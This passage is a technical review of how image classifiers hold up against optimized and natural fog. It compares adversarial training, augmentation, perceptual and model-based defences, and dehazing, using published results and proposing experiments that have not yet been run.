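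An adversarial attack optimizes its changes rather than adding random noise, and could in principle make them at any scale. But ordinary networks are highly sensitive to fine patterns, so an attack limited to small changes has the most effect at fine scales.

### Evidence from single waves

Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency:

1. Choose one wave pattern.
2. Add it to the test pictures at a fixed strength.
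3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies and draw the error rates as a heat map.

The ordinary network was highly sensitive to every wave except those of the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training, though quite different methods, both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest ones, as the explanation predicts.

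Later researchers have treated the trade-off as fairly general. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes a targeted gain in robustness to Gaussian noise that comes with a marked loss in robustness to fog, and calls for training methods that protect against one kind of change without weakening protection against others.

### Where the explanation is weaker

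The explanation fits the contrast result less well than the fog result. Lowering a picture's contrast scales every frequency by the same factor, so broad patches and fine detail keep their relative strength. The difference between the clear and faded pictures is mostly low-frequency, but only because photographs are. Lowering the contrast adds nothing to the broad patches that would mislead a network relying on them.

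In this case, a simpler explanation may be that the network has learned to ignore faint edges. If it has learned to give the same answer when each pixel value changes by up to 8 steps, it has also learned not to depend on differences of 16 steps or less, because an attacker could erase them by brightening the darker side of an edge by 8 and darkening the brighter side by 8. The thickest CIFAR-10 fog keeps 40% of the contrast, so a 30-step difference between a bird and the sky shrinks to 12 steps, which is within the range the network has learned to disregard.

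This account does not depend on frequency. It predicts harm from a uniform grey veil as well as from patchy fog, and the 30-point drop under the contrast corruption shows that low contrast can do great harm without any fog pattern. Both accounts could be right. Testing the trained networks separately on a fog pattern added at full contrast and on a uniform grey veil would show how much the pattern and the loss of contrast each contribute to the drop under fog.

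The trade-off is also avoidable. Patch Gaussian improved a ResNet-50's score in optimized fog, and the related Patch Uniform method did not hurt performance in benchmark fog. This may be because these methods add noise to only part of each training picture, so the rest keeps its fine detail and training still rewards the network for using it.

The gap between the wave experiments and optimized fog is larger. Yin and colleagues added fixed waves one at a time to tiny images, while the Fog attack combines many scales, lowers the contrast and adapts to the network. The low-frequency explanation for why L2 training fails to help against the Fog attack is reasonable, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested it on that attack.

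### Opposite effects on random and optimized damage

Kang and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks on 19 ordinary corruptions, using the same 100 ImageNet classes. Training against small changes generally raised average accuracy on the corrupted images, while training against larger ones often lowered it, mostly because the networks had become worse at classifying clean images.

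Kaufmann and colleagues report a sharper contrast for ResNet-50s trained on all 1,000 classes. The random and optimized columns below are averages over their eight main attacks, which exclude fog. Lower ImageNet-C scores are better.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C score | Random versions | Optimized versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 54.5% | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
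| L2, limit 1,275 | 56.1% | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Adversarial training makes these networks worse at random damage and better at optimized damage.

The trained networks do worse than the ordinary one under random damage mostly because they do worse on clean pictures. The ordinary network keeps 73% of its clean accuracy under random damage, and the trained ones keep 75 to 77% of theirs. But under severe loss of contrast on CIFAR-10, training lowers the share kept from about 89% to about 64%, calculated using the clean accuracies from Kaufmann and colleagues. Fog and low contrast seem to be exceptions that an average over many corruptions would hide.

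The gains against optimized damage are uneven too:

| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Robustness to Snow improves a lot, as it did in the earlier experiment, but robustness to Kaleidoscope barely changes. Kaleidoscope is perhaps the closest of the eight attacks to fog, since its large polygons cover broad areas of the picture with a nearly even colour. The comparison is loose, because the polygons have sharp edges and strong colours, and an ordinary ResNet-50 already fails on most pictures with random polygons. Still, this is a second case where training on small pixel changes does almost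 nothing against large, even areas of added brightness.

### Defences designed for unforeseen attacks

Some researchers have tried to design training that carries over to attacks the developer didn't anticipate. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) give fog and snow as examples of the wider range of threats. They point out that most defences either offer guarantees for one kind of attack or use knowledge of the attack during training.

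Their own method, variation regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss that is large when attacked versions of the same picture produce very different values in the network's later layers. A network trained this way should respond more steadily to changes in general, possibly including changes it wasn't trained on.

Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, limits how different the training attack can make a picture look to a person, as estimated from the hidden layers of a classifier. The attack can recolour or warp a picture in ways a pixel limit would forbid. Thick fog is probably still outside the limit, because a foggy photograph looks plainly different from a clear one. A looser limit would have the same problem as a loose pixel norm. If the method protects against fog, it probably does so by generalizing from other changes.

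Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-50s with 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean | Average, eight optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, limit 4,800 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

The paper describes perceptual training as raising accuracy against the attacks to 26.2%, from 22.6% for the best norm-bounded training. However, its full results include an L2-trained network at 25.0%, which reduces the advantage to 1.2 points, although the perceptual network is also 3.4 points better on clean pictures. Variation regularization adds another 3.3 points against the attacks but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 5.6 points.

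They also cite a third method, dual manifold adversarial training, by Lin and colleagues (2020). It combines ordinary pixel attacks with attacks on the inputs of a generative network, which change the image but keep it looking like a natural photograph. This might cover some broad lighting changes that pixel attacks miss, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

These averages are weak evidence about robustness to fog, because in the experiment by Kang and colleagues the mean more than tripled without a substantial gain on fog. The last three rows differ so little that their order could easily reverse in a fog test.

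### Training on several attacks, or on more pictures

Training against several perturbations at once might protect against a wider range of attacks. Kang and colleagues tried this by attacking each picture in two ways and training on whichever version produced the larger loss. When the perturbations were large, the networks overfitted. One network trained against L-infinity and Elastic attacks reached about 90% accuracy on both for its training pictures. On new pictures it scored 35% and 74%, while networks trained against each attack separately scored 74% and 76%. A second run that differed only in its random seed gave 47% and 44%.

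With smaller perturbations, training on both attacks jointly worked about as well as training on each separately. But Kang and colleagues doubted that joint training would help against an attack that resembles neither, and fog is such an attack.

A later method avoids at least the overfitting. Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce useful training noise for several norm-bounded attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, along with PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other intricate images:

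| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Average, eight optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| PixMix | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, limit 4, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L2, limit 255 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L-infinity, limit 4, with generated pictures | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Combining PixMix with L-infinity training improves both columns over L-infinity training alone, which is unusual, since most defences trade one for the other.

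Meta Noise Generation scores 51.1%, only 5.3 points above the L2-trained network in the table. Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger advantage because they compare it with what they call the best norm-bounded baseline, which scores 21.4%. The network in the last row was trained with ordinary L-infinity training on a version of CIFAR-10 that a generative model had expanded a thousandfold. It matches Meta Noise Generation and scores 3.5 points higher on clean images.

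## What does training against optimized fog change?

Training on optimized fog makes a network far more resistant to that same fog. Averaged over the six fog strengths that Kang and colleagues use, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 12% of images correctly, while ResNet-50s trained on the Fog attack classify about 75% correctly. Training on the other attacks they used, including snow, stripes, warping and pixel noise, never produced a high fog score. It is much less clear how far the resistance extends to fog from other generators.

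### The recipe and its cost

The recipe is ordinary adversarial training with the Fog attack in place of pixel noise. For each batch of training pictures:

1. Pick a wrong target class at random for each picture.
2. Draw a fog strength uniformly between 0 and a chosen maximum.
3. Run ten steps of the attack against the network as it currently stands.
4. Update the network's weights, using only the foggy pictures.

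Varying the strength mainly improves accuracy under weak attacks. But a network trained at strengths up to the maximum of 8192 still gets very few nearly clear pictures. Only 1.6% of its training fog has a strength below 128, so 90 passes through the training set include about one and a half passes' worth of thin fog.

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Kang and colleagues report that one adversarial training run takes at least 192 GPU-hours, or a full day on one of their eight-GPU machines. Testing a trained network at one attack strength takes one GPU-hour, so a complete fog score takes six.

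### Accuracy at the six strengths

The table gives the ATA, in percent, for fog and six other attacks. The columns run from the weakest to the strongest setting, and each attack has its own scale.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
| L1-JPEG | 84.8 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 |
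| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 19.9 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |
| L-infinity | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |

ATA uses the accuracy of the best network at each strength, so the numbers in a row may come from different networks. The best network was usually trained on attacks with a higher maximum strength than the test attack, since most of its training attacks were weaker than that maximum. A network that gets 64.7% in the thickest fog could therefore get less than 85.8% in the thinnest.

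Training on light fog seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. A network that gets 85.8% of pictures right in thin optimized fog should do at least as well on clear ones, and an ordinary network gets 86.7% of clear pictures right. By the same reasoning, a network trained on heavy fog should get at least 64.7% of clear pictures right, but that bound is too low to show whether its drop in accuracy is also small.

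### Why does thicker fog do so little extra harm?

Between the fourth and sixth columns, the fog strength rises fourfold, from 2048 to 8192, and accuracy falls by only 3.7 points. A fourfold increase in strength lowers accuracy by 24 points for Snow and by more than 50 for Elastic, L2, Gabor and L-infinity.

If the attack blends fog as ImageNet-C does, which is still a guess, the photograph would keep 11% of its contrast at 2048 and 3% at 8192, while the fog pattern's weight would rise only from 89% to 97%. Increases beyond 2048 would therefore hardly change the fog and would mainly reduce the photograph's remaining contrast. At 8192 the pattern would have 32 times the photograph's weight, yet the trained network still classifies most pictures correctly.

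One possible explanation is that the network learns to filter out the fog. Take a filter that subtracts from each pixel the average of its left and right neighbours. Where brightness rises steadily, as it does across a smooth bank of fog, the result is zero. At a sharp edge where brightness jumps by 100 steps out of 255, the result is 50 on one side and −50 on the other. Image classifiers can easily learn filters of this kind. Fog weakens the response to the edge but does not bury it:

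| Fog strength | Contrast kept | Response to the 100-step edge |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 33% | 17 |
| 2048 | 11% | 5.5 |
| 4096 | 6% | 2.9 |
| 8192 | 3% | 1.5 |

A later layer of the network can amplify a weak filter response, provided the fog's own texture produces little response in the same filter. In the mildest ImageNet-C texture, the fine random numbers change most pixels by a small fraction of a step, so even a response of 1.5 stands out. In the roughest texture, they change pixels by about a step. An edge of 20 steps, which is more typical of a photograph, would then give a response of 0.3 at strength 8192 and disappear among the fog's own detail. Under the filter explanation, accuracy should therefore drop a good deal between strengths 2048 and 8192 in rough fog but hardly at all in smooth fog. The measured drop of 3.7 points fits that explanation only if the attack's fog is fairly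 smooth.

The explanation also depends on fractional pixel values. Kang and colleagues keep attacked pixel values between 0 and 255 but don't mention rounding them. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, and at strength 8192 an edge of 20 steps shrinks to 0.6 of a step, so rounding would destroy much of the photograph's detail. Camera noise would destroy more. Part of the plateau may therefore come from leaving the values unrounded, which would also help explain why a network can still classify foggy images that confuse people. Rounding the attacked images before classifying them would be an easy way to check.

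A rival explanation is that the attack stops getting stronger. Accuracy under L1-JPEG also falls by less than five points at its last doubling, although L1-JPEG changes the coefficients of a compressed picture and need not produce anything smooth. L1-JPEG may have little room left to change the picture, since no pixel can go below black or above white. In the Fog attack, the steps that move the random numbers are the same size at every strength, so a higher strength doesn't let the search rearrange the fog any more freely.

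The search may also miss the most harmful fog. Kang and colleagues say they are not confident that PGD gets close to the worst case for Fog, Snow, Gabor or Elastic. They also warn about gradient masking, in which a network learns to produce uninformative gradients instead of correct answers. Running the attack for longer doesn't reliably reveal masking, because the gradients may remain misleading. Better tests would be to optimize fog against one fog-trained network and try it on another, or to search using only the classifier's outputs, as the cloud attack by Ma and colleagues does. If either did more harm than the direct attack, the 64.7% would be too high.

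### What carries over to other attacks?

If the filter explanation is right, fog training should help little against pixel noise and could make a network more vulnerable to it. Networks trained on noise seem to rely on broad patches and ignore fine detail, while a network that filters out smooth fog would do the opposite.

The results of Kang and colleagues are consistent with this, but only in a general way. Training against any single attack in their comparison, including fog, left a network with low scores against several others. They conclude that adversarial training does not provide robustness to unforeseen attacks, and they apply this conclusion to their new attacks, such as Fog.

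If training against Fog also helps against other attacks, Snow and Gabor are the most likely ones. Across networks trained on neither of the two attacks being compared, scores against Fog, Gabor and Snow were highly correlated with one another, but Fog scores had a low correlation with Elastic scores. A shared defence against Fog, Gabor and Snow is plausible because all three lay a pattern over the picture, whereas Elastic moves its pixels.

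But a correlation doesn't measure the size of a gain. If three networks score 14, 16 and 18 against Fog and 20, 40 and 60 against Snow, the correlation is perfect, though all three do poorly against Fog. Something like this must have happened with L2 training, which helped substantially against Snow but not against Fog. Each correlation is also based on only seven networks.

Transfer can also depend on the strength of the training. In an example Kang and colleagues published with their summary of the work, light training against L-infinity noise improved accuracy under an L1 attack, but heavier training reduced it again. Fog training could behave the same way, so a result for one maximum strength would not settle whether it transfers.

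The 2023 revision offers a fair way to test this. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training on their eight main attacks but not on Fog, so a fog-trained network would qualify. They report no such network. Kang and colleagues didn't test this either, because their joint training paired L-infinity noise with L2, L1 and Elastic attacks but never with Fog.

### Would random fog do as well?

Training on random fog would take about an eleventh as much computation as training on optimized fog, since it needs no attack steps. It might work, because the network trained on optimized fog copes with the evaluation attack even though the short training attack can move the random numbers less than a quarter as far. The network may have learned to ignore fog in general, and random fog of the same strengths could perhaps teach that too. Kang and colleagues did not include a network trained on random fog, so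 their experiments cannot separate the benefit of seeing fog from the benefit of seeing optimized fog.

The closest evidence comes from Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. A perturbation set is the collection of changed pictures that an attacker may choose from. They do not write a formula for it but learn it from examples:

1. Collect pairs of pictures, each with a clear version and a damaged one.
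2. Train a generative network to recreate the damaged version from the clear one and a short list of numbers that describe the damage.
3. Limit the size of that list. Every picture the network can produce within the limit belongs to the set.

An attacker can then optimize the list of numbers, much as the Fog attack optimizes the numbers behind its noise field. Wong and Kolter did this for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A classifier trained on worst-case members of the learned set kept 66% accuracy against such an attack, compared with 17.8% for one trained directly on the corrupted pictures, without optimization.

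This large gap suggests that random fog alone would be a poor substitute for optimized fog. However, the comparison favours the first classifier, because it was trained with the same generative network that produced the test attacks. The attacks could exploit any quirks in that network's images that real corruptions lack, and only the first classifier had learned to resist them. The figures also combine many corruptions, and the results for fog alone might differ.

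Training with the learned set also improved accuracy on ordinary corrupted images, with no attacker involved, by 3 to 5% over training directly on the corruptions.

*Position* (2024), a paper on defending against multiple types of attack, notes that researchers have used learned sets against single, known attacks but not to prepare for unforeseen ones. It adds that most work on unforeseen attacks concerns changes too small to see. That work doesn't cover optimized fog, which makes visible changes to an image.

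### Benchmark fog

A network should be at least as accurate in random fog as in optimized fog of the same kind and strength, because the attack starts with random fog and changes it to cause more errors. If the guess about blending is right, the thickest ImageNet-C fog has a strength of 765. Fog-trained networks get 79.0% of pictures right at 512 and 68.4% at 2048, so they should get at least about 70% right in that fog.

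That is a floor, not a measured gain. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 46% in benchmark fog, but that figure covers 1,000 classes and all five severities. It would score higher on 100 classes, perhaps much higher. The two fogs may also differ in texture.

Kang and colleagues compared random and optimized damage of the same type for JPEG compression and elastic warping. Training against stronger JPEG attacks kept improving resistance to optimized JPEG damage, but accuracy on ordinary JPEG damage began to fall, though it stayed above that of a normally trained network. Heavy training against elastic attacks also began to hurt accuracy on ordinary warping. They explain that random damage is easier to handle, so the extra resistance helps little and is outweighed by the loss of accuracy on undamaged images.

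If fog follows this pattern, moderate fog training will help most in benchmark fog, and training up to 8192 will lose part of that gain. But benchmark fog is harder for ordinary networks than mild compression, so there is more to gain from training on it.

### Depth-based haze

Within a small patch of one object, depth-based haze looks much like the fog in the Fog attack, because both produce a fainter copy of the object plus nearly even grey. A fine-detail filter should therefore work on both. Strength 2048 seems to correspond to a transmission of 0.11, which in real fog would put an object at about three quarters of the visibility distance.

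Contrast varies within a hazy street scene, so a nearby fence keeps strong edges while the car behind it has only faint ones. A network trained on the Fog attack has probably always seen the whole picture fade by the same amount. It may therefore have learned to amplify everything equally, in which case the fence's edges would overwhelm the car's. AdvHaze makes this problem worse by varying the haze density from place to place.

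More direct evidence about haze comes from Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*. They start with a model of natural variation, *G*(*x*, δ), which turns a picture *x* into a version with different weather or lighting, according to the settings δ. Training then means solving

minimize, over the network's weights, the average of the largest loss *L*( *f*(*G*(*x*, δ)), *y* ) over δ.

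The search for a bad δ can follow the gradient, or it can draw several values at random and keep the worst. *G* can be a known formula or a network learned from data. Training on the Fog attack fits the same scheme, with the diamond-square algorithm and the blend as *G* and the random numbers as δ. (The random targets make it a slightly different search.)

Robey and colleagues tested the approach on twelve datasets, including ImageNet-C and CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic signs in difficult conditions. The conditions included haze, fog, snow, rain and low contrast. Their networks did significantly better than networks trained with ordinary training, norm-bounded adversarial training or data augmentation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's doctoral thesis, also lists haze among the conditions where the method beats ordinary and norm-bounded training.

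This supports the idea that training on bad cases of the right kind of haze helps in ordinary haze, and that training on pixel noise helps less. It does not show resistance to optimized haze, because the tests measure accuracy in the conditions themselves, not under an attack on δ. The method also assumes that the developer knows which condition to expect, since a *G* learned from pictures needs examples of it. A network trained on one kind of haze could still fail when an attacker uses another.

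### Removing the fog before classification

The alternative to training the classifier is to clean the picture first. A dehazing method estimates the transmission and the airlight and then reverses the scattering formula:

*I* = (*H* − *A*(1 − *t*)) / *t*

Dividing by *t* restores the contrast but also magnifies everything else the attacker added. Perfectly dehazing a FogFool picture would make the added pattern 2.5 times as strong. If that pattern causes most of the errors, as the results with random fog suggest, dehazing by formula may not help much.

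Fog from a noise field causes a different problem, because most dehazing methods assume that the airlight is the same everywhere. Suppose a method correctly estimates the transmission as 0.25 but assumes an airlight of 0.5 at a point where the noise field is 0.6. The restored pixel is then too bright by 0.1 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 0.3, or about 77 steps. Dehazing would restore the photograph's contrast but leave bright and dark patches three times as strong as those in the noise field.

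A neural network trained to remove fog need not follow the formula, and it could learn to subtract an uneven airlight. But dehazing networks are open to attack for the same reason that classifiers are. An attacker can follow the gradient of the dehazing network's error and find a small change to the hazy picture that spoils the restored one. To fool the whole system, the attacker treats the dehazing network *D* and the classifier *f* as one network and maximizes

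*L*( *f*(*D*(*F*(*x*, θ))), *y* )

over the fog parameters θ. The chain rule passes through *D* as it does through any other layer.

A defender could use a dehazing step that gives no useful gradient, but that would probably only slow the attacker down, because an attacker can search using only the model's outputs. Kaufmann and colleagues require every defence on their benchmark to let attackers compute gradients, because earlier defences that depended on hiding them turned out to be ineffective.

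How well a dehazing network works may also depend on the fog it was trained on, as the SynFog comparison suggested, and optimized fog would probably differ more from the training fog than anything in that comparison. The defender could add optimized fog to the dehazing network's training data, but that would be adversarial training again, with a second network to train.

### Training runs that nobody has reported

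Gao and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on AdvHaze pictures, and the FogFool experiments tested compression and smoothing as defences but not retraining. Retraining against either attack would take a modest amount of compute. AdvHaze takes ten steps, as the Fog attack does in training, and the depth of each photograph needs estimating only once, so training on 100 ImageNet classes should take about the same 192 GPU-hours. FogFool takes twenty steps, but UCM has only 2,100 pictures, compared with roughly 130,000 in the 100 ImageNet classes, so the same number of passes would take about six GPU-hours.

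A network trained on AdvHaze would probably have to cope with contrast that varies across the image, which the Fog attack doesn't produce. Training on FogFool would probably teach a network mostly to resist a soft, faint pattern on top of random fog. Ordinary L-infinity training on randomly fogged images might work nearly as well against FogFool, even though L-infinity training on clear images fails against the Fog attack.

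Testing the existing fog-trained networks would take even less computation. Kang and colleagues have released ResNet-50s trained on fog at each of the six strengths. Running them on ImageNet-C fog or on the depth-based fog of Kar and colleagues takes one pass per picture, and attacking them with AdvHaze takes ten steps instead of the 200 in a standard Fog evaluation.
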